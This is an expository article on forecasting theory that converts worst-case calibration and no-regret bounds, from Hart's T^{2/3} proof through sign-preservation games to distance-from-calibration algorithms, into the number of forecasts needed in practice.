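# How Many Forecasts It Takes for Calibration and No-Regret Guarantees to Matter

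## What do calibration and no-regret guarantees promise?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely a future event is, such as rain tomorrow, a loan default, or a candidate's election win. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades. Prediction markets produce them as prices, since a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. More recently, language models with search tools have become forecasters too. A single forecast is almost impossible to fault, because rain after a forecast of 30% doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. People therefore judge forecasters on long records, and the theory of forecasting mostly uses two standards. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability $p$ happen in a share $p$ of cases, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast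 of 30%. A forecaster has low *regret* if its record is nearly as good as that of whichever adviser in some fixed set turned out to be best.

In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many editors rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report. Other algorithms give a similar guarantee for regret. All these guarantees are for the long run, so their practical value depends on how many forecasts that requires.

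### The forecasting game

The setting is a game of $T$ rounds, each with the same steps.

1. The forecaster announces a probability $p$ that some event will happen.
2. The outcome $y$ arrives: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not.
3. A scoring rule turns $p$ and $y$ into a loss.
4. The forecaster, having seen the outcome, goes on to the next question.

A person or program that works this way is an *online forecaster*. A forecast is *resolved* once its outcome is known, and $T$ is the number of resolved forecasts. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) study the version in which an adversary picks each outcome knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds, but without seeing the current forecast.

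A made-up ten-day example shows how the definitions work. The forecaster has two sources, an almanac that gives 40% every day and a barometer rule that gives 70% when the pressure falls and 30% otherwise. Both are *experts*, the learning-theory term for any source of forecasts an algorithm can use, skilled or not.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
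| Rain | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Forecaster | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Almanac | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Barometer rule | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

To get the *calibration error*, group the days by forecast. If the forecaster used the probability $p$ on $n(p)$ days and it rained on $m(p)$ of them, the error is

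$$\sum_p |m(p) - p\,n(p)|.$$

The forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain on five days, so we would expect four of them to be rainy, and three were. 20% on the other five days implies one rainy day, and there was one. The forecaster's calibration error is therefore 1 + 0 = 1, or 0.1 per forecast. The almanac's error is zero, because it gave 40% on all ten days and it rained on four.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference $(p-y)^2$. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast costs 0.22 or 1.61. Lower is better for both. Over the ten days the totals are these:

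| | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 1.0 | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| Almanac | 0.0 | 2.40 | 6.73 |
| Barometer rule | 1.0 | 2.10 | 6.11 |

*Regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. Here the barometer rule did best, so the regret is 0.10 in Brier score (0.01 per forecast) and 0.28 in log score. If the almanac had been the only expert, the regret would have been negative.

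Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually believes. That was the aim from the start. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge" or play the system. (His formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice today's.)

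The Brier and log scores differ most at the extremes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary football match in which Brazil beats Ghana after one forecaster has put 100% on a draw. That forecaster's Brier penalty is 1, the maximum, but the log penalty is infinite, and no later run of good forecasts can make up for it. The two scores can also rank sensible forecasters differently. One who gave Brazil 55%, a draw 45% and Ghana 0% does better on the log score than one who gave 50%, 30% and 20%, but slightly worse on the Brier score.

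### Calibration is not accuracy

In the ten-day example, the source with perfect calibration has the worst scores. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) sets out a standard extreme case, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who gives 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0. A forecaster who gives 50% every day is also calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.25 per day, and the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A third forecaster, who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, is badly calibrated, because it always rains when the forecast is 75% and never when it is 25%. Yet this forecaster's Brier score is only 0.0625, and the forecasts completely separate wet days from dry ones.

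Brier already warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Dawid (1982) remarked in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain passes the calibration test.

A little algebra separates the two qualities. Take all the days on which the forecast was $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them on which it rained. The average Brier score on those days is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Expand this, add and subtract $q^2$, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in a few lines, and the result is

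$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The whole Brier score splits in the same way when we average over all the forecasts, weighting each by how often it occurs. The calibration term, $(p-q)^2$, measures how far the label on a group of days is from how often the event occurred on those days. The term $q(1-q)$ is the variance left inside the group, which is small when the forecaster has grouped similar days together. Foster and Hart call the average of this second term the refinement score, and changing the labels does not affect it.

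For the ten days, the forecaster's 0.22 per day splits into 0.02 for calibration and 0.20 for refinement. The barometer rule has 0.01 and 0.20, so it told the days apart no better than the forecaster did, but its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. The almanac has 0 and 0.24. Meteorologists usually write the refinement score as the variance of the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, minus a term for *resolution*, the ability to tell cases apart. The forecaster's resolution is 0.04 and the almanac's is zero. The calibration part of the score squares the gaps between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, while the calibration error uses their absolute size, but if either measure shrinks to zero per forecast, so does the other.

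Improving the calibration part alone can make forecasts much worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for correcting the probabilities of image classifiers that earlier work had ranked best on calibration error. On a test with 100 kinds of image, averaged over seven classifiers, the method cut the calibration part by more than 90%, but it also cut the share of images classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score.

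Calibration matters because people act on forecast probabilities. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports it separately from accuracy because a forecaster can separate likely from unlikely events well and still be overconfident, which misleads anyone weighing the stated probabilities against the consequences of each choice. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves a theorem about someone who takes the forecasts at face value and chooses the action that would be best if they were true. Calibration is equivalent to this person having no regret in the long run, whatever the stakes, provided they are bounded. "No regret" here means that no other rule for choosing actions from the same forecasts would have done better. When a calibrated forecaster says 50% every day, no other rule does better, because the forecasts don't distinguish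 one day from another.

Low regret, like calibration, doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. It means only that the forecaster did nearly as well as the best expert in the comparison. If the only experts are constant forecasts, the best of them on the alternating days is 50%, so a forecaster who says 50% every day has zero regret.

### Guarantees against any sequence of outcomes

Most statistical guarantees assume something about how the outcomes are generated, and Dawid's theorem depends entirely on such an assumption. It shows that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. But that certainty is the forecaster's own and holds under the model that produced the forecasts, so the theorem guarantees nothing about actual calibration if the model is wrong. Dawid thought the required certainty was an embarrassment for the theory,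 since no realistic forecaster has that much faith in its own calibration.

A *worst-case guarantee* drops the assumption and holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm. To guarantee calibration, the forecaster must randomize. An opponent who saw each forecast first could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would miss by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster therefore chooses between nearby probabilities partly at random, and the opponent must choose the outcome without seeing which one was picked. The theorem bounds the expected error over those random choices.

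Regret arises from the same change of viewpoint. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it through a guessing game with squared losses. If the numbers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the best strategy is to guess the mean every time. Without a distribution there is no true mean, so the player is compared with the best fixed guess in hindsight. The regret is the player's total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of that guess. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret divided by $T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, but its regret may still be large for any particular $T$.

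Guaranteeing calibration takes longer without assumptions about the weather. Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and the forecaster knows this and always says 50%. After $T$ days, the number of rainy days will still differ from half by about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ on average, so the expected calibration error per forecast falls to 0.1 after 16 days and 0.01 after about 1,600. Hart's worst-case proof guarantees the same two levels after 1,000 days and a million days. Real weather isn't chosen to make forecasts fail, so a forecaster may well be calibrated long before the theorem applies. Until then, evidence of its calibration has to come from its record or from assumptions about the world.

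### From a rate to a number of forecasts

Theorists usually state these guarantees as rates. The classical bound on calibration error, $T^{2/3}$, limits the total error over all $T$ rounds. It grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, so with eight times as many forecasts, the bound is only four times as large. Users care about the error per forecast, which is the total divided by $T$. The bound on this error is $T^{2/3}/T = T^{-1/3}$, which halves with eight times as many forecasts.

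The *required number of forecasts* is the smallest $T$ at which the bound per forecast falls below a stated error $\varepsilon$. If the total is at most $C\,T^a$, for some constant $C$ and an exponent $a$ below 1, then dividing by $T$ and solving gives

$$T \ge \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

For $a = 1/2$ the exponent on the right is 2, and for $a = 2/3$ it is 3. An error of 0.05 in the table below means that forecasts and frequencies differ by five percentage points on average.

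| Bound on the total error | Error 0.10 | Error 0.05 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| $2\,T^{1/2}$ | 400 | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $2\,T^{2/3}$ | 8,000 | 64,000 | 8,000,000 |

The rows with a 2 in front show that doubling the constant multiplies the required number of forecasts by eight. Most papers in this field give the rate only as $O(T^{2/3})$, which means "at most some constant times $T^{2/3}$" and leaves the constant open. A rate without its constant therefore gives an order of magnitude at best. The 2/3 exponent for calibration was the best known for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it in 2025 by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson then gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.6629, but no constant. If the constant were 1 for both exponents, the number of forecasts required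 for an error of 0.1 would fall from 1,000 to about 930, but if the new constant were 3% larger, that gain would disappear.

Hart's proof includes its constants, but the number of forecasts it gives depends heavily on how carefully the estimate is made, even with the same forecaster and weather. For an error of 0.1, the main figure is 1,000 forecasts. A slightly simpler estimate in the same proof gives 10,000, and a more careful one gives 760.

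A daily rain forecaster passes 1,000 forecasts in under three years but would need some 2,700 years to make a million. Wang and colleagues tested their AI systems on 287 questions, and Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000. With a constant of 1, a $T^{2/3}$ bound allows an error of 15 percentage points per forecast at 287 forecasts and 7 at 3,000. With a constant of 4, the bound at 287 would be above 50 points, which is useless because anyone can keep the error within 50 points by saying 50% every time. The models in both tests also answered every question without learning how the earlier ones had come out, so the theorems' online setting does not match these tests.

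A guarantee can therefore be true but uninformative for the number of forecasts anyone has. Whether this is common or specific to this one bound depends on the definition of calibration, the number of experts and the constants. For rare, high-stakes events, a forecaster may see only a handful of outcomes in a lifetime, so the proofs are useful only if their guarantees are informative at such small numbers.

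## How many forecasts does worst-case calibration take?

In 1985, Oakes's *Self-calibrating priors do not exist* and Dawid's comment on it showed that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration. A forecaster is deterministic if the record so far fully determines its next forecast. An opponent who knows the method can therefore work out each forecast in advance, then choose rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and dry weather otherwise. Days with the same forecast then all have the same outcome, so their errors never cancel, and the calibration error per forecast stays at 0.5 or more however long the record is.

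This argument depends on treating 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. Smooth calibration error treats them as nearly the same, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic forecaster that succeeds under that measure. Under the standard definition, the forecaster has to randomize.

### Why a random choice helps

Suppose it has so far rained on two fewer days than expected among those with a forecast of 40%, and on two more than expected among those with a forecast of 60%. Today the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between the two numbers. If it rains, a forecast of 40% cuts the shortfall by 0.6, while a forecast of 60% adds 0.4 to the excess. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40% adds 0.4 to the shortfall, while a forecast of 60% cuts the excess by 0.6. Whether or not it rains, the total error falls by 0.1 on average. The opponent can't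 prevent this because it has to choose the weather without seeing the coin.

*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives the general form of this example, which Foster and Hart named forecast hedging. The method works only when there is a shortfall at the lower number and an excess at the higher one. If the pattern were reversed, the same coin toss would increase the error, so a guarantee for every sequence requires a fuller argument.

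### Hart's proof

Foster and Vohra stated their 1998 theorem for the limit as the number of forecasts goes to infinity. The simplest way to get a convergence rate is an argument that Hart made at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem in 1995, which Foster and Vohra included in their paper.

1. Suppose that the forecaster knows, each day, the probability with which the opponent will make it rain.
2. Round this probability to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced values. The rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2m)$, so over $T$ days it adds at most $T/(2m)$ to the calibration error.
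3. Add the noise. Over $n$ days that share a forecast, chance alone makes the number of rainy days stray from its expected value by up to about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$ on average. The sum over all $m$ values is largest when the forecaster uses each of them on $T/m$ days, and it is then $m \times \tfrac12\sqrt{T/m} = \tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$.
4. Choose $m$. At $m = T^{1/3}$ the rounding cost and the noise cost are both $\tfrac12 T^{2/3}$, and the total is $T^{2/3}$.
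5. Use the minimax theorem to drop the supposition in step 1.

The choice of $m$ is a compromise, because a finer grid reduces the rounding but splits the record into smaller groups, in which chance matters more. For 8,000 forecasts, the effects are as follows.

| Grid values | Rounding cost | Noise cost | Error per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 100 | 0.113 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 0.050 |
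| 30 | 133 | 245 | 0.047 |
| 80 | 50 | 400 | 0.056 |

Qiao and Valiant mention that weather services typically round the chance of rain to steps of 5% or 10%. With steps of 10%, a forecaster can't guarantee an error below five percentage points, because if it rains at random on 55% of days, each announced number is at least that far off in the long run. The forecaster also can't give an unlikely event a probability below the lowest allowed value, which is 2.5% with 20 values spaced as in Hart's proof.

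A forecaster that knows the opponent's strategy can do well against it by rounding. Step 5 is surprising because having such a forecaster for each strategy doesn't generally imply that a single forecaster does well against all of them. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this inference is valid in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, provided that the players may choose among them at random. The grid and the fixed number of days make the forecasting game finite, so a single randomized forecaster exists that keeps the expected error within $T^{2/3}$ without knowing anything about the opponent.

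The theorem doesn't give a method for finding this forecaster. A strategy here specifies a forecast for every possible history of weather and forecasts, so the number of strategies is enormous. But practical algorithms achieve the same rate. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that Foster published in 1999. Foster's algorithm keeps a running error for each value on the grid and chooses its forecasts to push all of these errors toward zero together.

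### Forecasters who repair old errors

The exponent 2/3 can't be improved for a forecaster who reports the grid value nearest the known probability. Qiao and Valiant show this with an opponent who divides the days into equal stretches and raises the chance of rain from one stretch to the next. With 1,000 days, the opponent uses ten stretches of 100 days, with chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster then reports ten different numbers, each with its own noise, and ends with a calibration error of about 30.

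A forecaster who says 55% on all 1,000 days does better. The chances average 55%, so the surpluses and shortfalls of the ten stretches mostly cancel, and the total error is only about 10. The opponent can counter this with what Qiao and Valiant call early stopping. After 300 days there have been about 60 rainy days, while the 55% forecasts implied 165. If the opponent keeps the remaining 700 days dry, no later forecast can reduce the shortfall of 105, and the final error per forecast is at least 0.1.

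Forecasters can also cancel past errors by making forecasts they know to be wrong. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of the first 300 days, then rain is certain for 300 days, and then dry weather is certain for 300 more. The forecaster says 50% during the coin-toss period, and it rains on, say, 143 days instead of the expected 150. The forecaster then says 50% on 14 of the days when it knows it will rain. Each of those days reduces the shortfall by half a day, so the calibration error for the 50% forecasts falls to zero. If it had rained too often during the coin-toss period, the forecaster could have said 50% on some of the dry days instead.

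These maneuvers explain why the exact rate is hard to find. A lower bound is a limit on what any forecaster can guarantee, so proving one requires designing weather that causes errors no forecaster can repair. Improving the upper bound requires finding a forecaster that repairs its errors better than Hart's does.

### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced this contest to a board game. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a chance of rain, increasing from left to right. In each round the opponent picks an empty cell, which stands for a long stretch of days with that chance of rain. The forecaster then puts a sign in the cell. A plus means that the stretch had more rainy days than forecast, and a minus means that it had fewer. The forecaster can partly control the sign by raising or lowering its forecasts.

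Each new move erases every plus to its right and every minus to its left, because the forecaster can offset an earlier excess during a drier stretch and an earlier shortfall during a wetter one. The opponent wants as many signs as possible to remain, since each remaining sign is an error that the forecaster could not offset.

Here are three rounds on a board of seven cells.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
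|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | | | | + | | | |
| After round 2 | | | | + | | − | |
| After round 3 | | | | + | + | − | |

The opponent starts in the middle. The forecaster answers with a plus, which only a move to its left could erase, so the opponent goes right, to cell 6. The forecaster answers with a minus, which only a move to its right could erase, so the opponent goes to cell 5, between the two. All three signs survive. If the forecaster had chosen the opposite sign at either step, the opponent would have gone the other way, as in a binary search. If the opponent instead worked through the cells from left to right, the forecaster would answer each move with a minus and the next move would erase it, leaving only one sign after seven rounds.

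After round 3 the opponent has no safe move. Choosing cell 7 loses the minus, and choosing any of cells 1 to 3 loses both pluses. The opponent can preserve every sign for only three rounds on seven cells and eight rounds on 255 cells, which is too few to improve much on plain coin tosses.

Qiao and Valiant got further by nesting boards. They replaced each of the 255 cells with a smaller board of 255 cells and had the opponent play eight rounds on each small board it visits. The majority sign on a finished small board counts as the forecaster's answer on the large one. Of the eight small boards visited, seven keep at least half of their signs and the last keeps all, so at least 36 of 64 signs survive. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of rounds by 8 and the guaranteed number of surviving signs by 4.5. To turn surviving signs into calibration error, the opponent has to balance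 the number of stretches against their length, because a short stretch leaves a small error. The best balance gives a lower bound of order $T^{0.528}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The only earlier lower bound was $T^{1/2}$, from tossing a fair coin every day.

### Better algorithms from the same game

The game also led to algorithms. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed the rules so that the opponent may reuse a cell once its sign has been erased. In the example above, a fourth move in cell 7 would erase the minus in cell 6, and the opponent could then use cell 6 again. With this change, a good strategy for either side carries over to the forecasting problem. If the opponent could always preserve a fixed share of $n$ signs after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, then no forecaster could improve on the exponent 2/3. If the forecaster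 can limit the number of remaining signs to a constant times $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, then some forecaster has error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

Dagan and colleagues proved that the forecaster can do this. Their strategy cuts the board in half and keeps halving the pieces. A move in the right half erases all the minuses in the left half, and a move in the left half erases all the pluses in the right half, so an opponent who keeps switching sides keeps losing signs. An opponent who plays on the left for a long time and then stays on the right loses the minuses on the left only once. The forecaster responds by favoring minuses on the right. This leaves fewer pluses in total, and the minuses already erased on the left offset the extra minuses on the right.

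The resulting forecaster runs many of these games at once on grids of different fineness. Each day it checks whether today's chance of rain could offset the error on an earlier forecast, and if so it repeats that forecast. Otherwise it uses one of the games to decide whether to shade today's number up or down. It may therefore announce 30% when the known chance of rain is 80%, because it has rained on too few of the earlier 30% days. That lowers the calibration error but would mislead anyone who needed to know today's chance of rain, so a better exponent doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

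The proof still started by assuming that the forecaster knows the chance of rain and then applied minimax, so it didn't give a usable procedure. Zhang provided one in July 2026 by giving the game-playing forecaster estimates instead of the true chances, and adding a correction layer in the style of Foster's 1999 algorithm to control the estimation error. The resulting bound is Dagan and colleagues' bound times a logarithmic factor. The procedure takes on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps. Theorists call this efficient because its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $T$, but with a constant of 1 it takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ steps for 8,000 forecasts.

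Neither work gives a value for the new exponent. Dai and Fishelson obtained an exponent of 0.662942 in October 2026 by simplifying the forecaster's strategy on the board and running fewer games at once. A numerical search over their strategy's settings lowered the exponent by only six billionths more, so a larger gain will probably need a new idea. Dagan and colleagues raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$. When Ji and Gu surveyed the bounds in November 2026, they listed no higher lower bound.

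### The bounds in numbers

The next table converts these rates into required numbers of forecasts, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

| Bound on the total error | What it means | Error 0.10 | Error 0.05 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{2/3}$, Hart | some forecaster achieves it | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{0.662942}$, Dai and Fishelson | some forecaster achieves it | 930 | 7,200 | 860,000 |
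| $T^{0.54389}$, Dagan and colleagues | no forecaster can guarantee less | 160 | 700 | 24,000 |
| $T^{0.528}$, Qiao and Valiant | no forecaster can guarantee less | 130 | 570 | 17,000 |

On this reading, the number of forecasts needed for an error of 0.05 is somewhere between 700 and 7,200. For an error of 0.01 it is between 24,000 and 860,000, and the gap widens further as the error shrinks.

The constants affect this comparison a good deal. Hart's proof does have a constant of 1, and small refinements lower it. With 30 grid values, the same proof guarantees an error of 0.05 after 6,750 forecasts instead of 8,000. Hart's more careful estimate of the noise lowers this to 5,720 forecasts, and guarantees an error of 0.01 after 676,600. These figures use the old exponent, yet they are lower than the table's figures for the new one.

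In the proof of the new exponent, Dai and Fishelson's bound on the number of surviving signs has a constant factor of more than $10^{20}$. Since a board can't hold more signs than it has cells, the bound is informative only on boards with more than about $10^{590}$ cells, and the number of forecasts would have to be greater still. The proof therefore doesn't improve on Hart's guarantee for any number of forecasts that someone could make. The strategy itself may perform much better than the bound, because Dai and Fishelson were trying to improve the exponent and did not try to keep the constant small.

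The lower bounds have the same weakness. Qiao and Valiant's proof includes a factor of 1/1,440 and several smaller ones, so their bound exceeds the one from coin tosses only beyond $10^{200}$ forecasts. Dagan and colleagues state no constant for theirs, so the only usable lower bound comes from coin tosses. According to Qiao and Valiant, no strategy against a fair coin beats forecasting 50% every day, which makes the expected error of about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ given earlier a lower bound too. No forecaster can therefore guarantee an error of 0.05 per forecast in fewer than 64 forecasts, or 0.01 in fewer than about 1,600.

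With the constants included, worst-case calibration to within 0.05 is known to take between 64 and 5,720 forecasts. For someone who forecasts rain once a day, that is between two months and almost 16 years. Calibration to within 0.01 would take the same forecaster between four years and about 1,850 years. Three decades of work on the exponent have not narrowed these ranges, although they have shown that the true rate for very long runs lies strictly between the two classical ones.

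### What kind of opponent?

The upper bounds hold for all opponents, but a lower bound matters in practice only if real events resemble the opponent it requires. Qiao and Valiant's opponent is *adaptive*, which means it watches the forecasts as they come, chooses the next stretch of weather based on the errors so far, and holds the weather fixed once the total error is large enough. Rain and most other events that people forecast don't behave like this.

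Qiao and Valiant suspected that their proof didn't need an adaptive opponent and that a random plan would work as well. Dagan and colleagues confirmed this with an *oblivious* opponent, who fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first forecast. In the smallest version of their construction, the board has four cells, with chances of rain of 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% and 75%. One coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 50% or 62.5% for the first half of the days, and another decides whether it is 37.5% or 75% for the second half. Whichever sign the error has after the first half, there is an even chance that the second half moves in the direction that can't correct it. The full construction repeats this pattern at many scales and forces a larger error than Qiao and Valiant's adaptive opponent does.

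A forecaster can therefore face these lower bounds even if nobody is trying to make it fail. The sequence still has to be very unusual. The chance of rain must hold steady long enough for an error to build up, then jump up or down unpredictably, and keep doing this over both short and long periods. Seasons and business cycles also change how often events happen, but there is no evident reason for them to follow this pattern. If the events are independent and each has a fixed chance, a forecaster who knows the average chance can announce it every time, and the noise is never larger than for a fair coin. Reducing the error to 0.05 then takes at most about 64 forecasts, though the forecaster needs evidence that the average is right and will stay right.

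Some events are harder to forecast than the worst case in the theorems, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. The guarantees all assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast just made. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose published chance of failure is above 50%, so those banks survive. If depositors took any lower figure as a sign that no rescue was coming and withdrew their money, the other banks would fail. The regulator and depositors would then be acting like the opponent of Oakes and Dawid, and randomizing the forecast wouldn't help, because they see the published number before they act. Few events depend on the forecast this completely, but to the extent that they do, no number of forecasts is enough for the guarantees to apply.

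## Do other definitions of calibration need fewer forecasts?

Suppose a forecaster facing the opponent of Oakes and Dawid alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. It then rains on half of the days, and every forecast is within a tenth of a percentage point of that frequency. The calibration error is still about 0.5 per forecast, because the standard definition evaluates each forecast value separately, and it always rains after 49.9% and never after 50.1%.

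Ji and Gu point out that the measure can fail like this without an opponent. If it rains on 500 of 1,000 days, a forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.0001% on the first day, 50.0002% on the second and so on, each day forms its own group. Each day is either wet or dry, so each forecast misses by about half. The total error jumps from 0 to about 500, although nobody who used the forecasts could tell the difference.

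### Measures that pool similar forecasts

*Smooth calibration error* removes the jump. It is the largest value that the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)$$

can take when $f$ gives every probability a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two probabilities differ by no more than the probabilities do. Without the second condition, this maximum would be the standard calibration error, since $f$ could be 1 wherever it rained more often than forecast and −1 wherever it rained less often. With it, 50.0001% and 50.0002% have practically the same weight, so the misses on wet and dry days cancel.

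*Distance from calibration* is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the 1,000-day example, moving every forecast back to 50% takes a total change of 0.5. The smooth error is never more than twice the distance, so here it is at most 1. The new measures aren't always smaller. For the forecaster in the ten-day example, whose forecasts implied five rainy days when there were four, all three measures equal 1.

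### An explicit guarantee

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) proves that a forecaster can keep the expected distance from calibration to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, but the proof gives no practical method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical method that fits in a few lines.

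1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into $m$ equal steps.
2. Each day, find two neighboring grid values such that it has rained at least as often as forecast at the lower one and at most as often at the upper one. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain less often than 0% of the time or more often than 100%.
3. Imagine a forecaster who sees the weather first and then picks the upper value if it rains and the lower value if it doesn't. Either choice works against the existing error at that value, so no value's error ever exceeds 1, and the total is at most $m+1$.
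4. The real forecaster has to speak first. It announces either of the two values, which puts it within $1/m$ of the imaginary forecaster, and it uses the imaginary forecaster's record to find the next day's pair.

Over $T$ days the real and imaginary forecasts differ by at most $T/m$ in total, so the distance from calibration is at most $T/m + m + 1$. Choosing $m=\sqrt{T}$ makes this bound $2\sqrt{T}+1$. The next table compares the required number of forecasts with the best figures from Hart's proof for the standard measure.

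| Measure | Error 0.10 | Error 0.05 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from calibration | 420 | 1,640 | 40,200 |
| Standard calibration error | 760 | 5,720 | 676,600 |

A daily rain forecaster now needs four and a half years to reach an error of 0.05, instead of almost 16. This is partly because the requirement is weaker, since the distance from calibration is never larger than the standard calibration error.

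The algorithm doesn't randomize, and its bound holds even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The bound therefore covers forecasts that change what they predict, which the standard guarantees don't. In the earlier example of the regulator and the bank depositors, nearly all the forecasts have to be close to 50% to meet the bound, and about half of the banks fail, so the distance from calibration is small. But the banks with forecasts just below 50% all fail and those with forecasts just above it all survive, so someone who prepares for a failure only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every time.

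### Why √T is the limit

Using a fair coin toss to decide whether it rains each day gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for the standard measure, but not for the smooth ones. Qiao and Zheng's forecaster forecasts slightly more than 50% when it has rained more often than forecast so far, and slightly less when it has rained less often. The smooth measures pool these forecasts, which the standard measure would put in separate groups, and the error then grows no faster than a power of $\log T$.

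Ji and Gu found an opponent that defeats this trick. In a game of 900 days, it keeps track of the surplus, which is the number of rainy days minus the sum of the forecasts. It sets the chance of rain at 50% plus a fortieth of the surplus, so a surplus of 4 makes the chance 60%. Once the surplus reaches 10, it makes it rain every day until the end, and once there is a shortfall of 10, it keeps every remaining day dry. After that, no forecast can reduce the error. (In general the threshold is $\sqrt{T}/3$.)

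If a forecaster always announces the true chance, the surplus drifts and may well reach 10. To reduce a surplus of 4 when the true chance is 60%, the forecaster has to announce more than 60%, say 61%. With a fair coin, the same correction would be 51% instead of 50%. Both forecasts are one point too high, but the definition of smooth error allows weights that grow with a forecast's distance from 50%. The first forecast is 11 points away and the second is 1 point away, so the first correction adds 11 times as much to the error. A forecaster who keeps correcting ends up with forecasts that are too far from 50% on both sides.

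Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth error of at least $9\sqrt{T}/155$, or about $0.058\sqrt{T}$, and an expected distance of at least half that. The opponent can even choose the weather in advance if it knows the forecaster's method. The best guarantee therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, but the upper and lower bounds have very different constants. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 per forecast takes at least 9 forecasts, and 40,200 are enough.

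### Calibration for people who act on forecasts

The bank example shows that a small distance from calibration doesn't protect people whose decision changes at a particular probability. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the harm directly. They calculate how much higher the average payoff of someone who trusts the forecasts would have been if each forecast had equaled the frequency observed after it. The *calibration decision loss* is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

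Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The standard calibration error is 0.2 per forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. With a threshold of 30%, they would lose, because they would take an umbrella on the days with a forecast of 40%, when the true chance of rain is only 20%.

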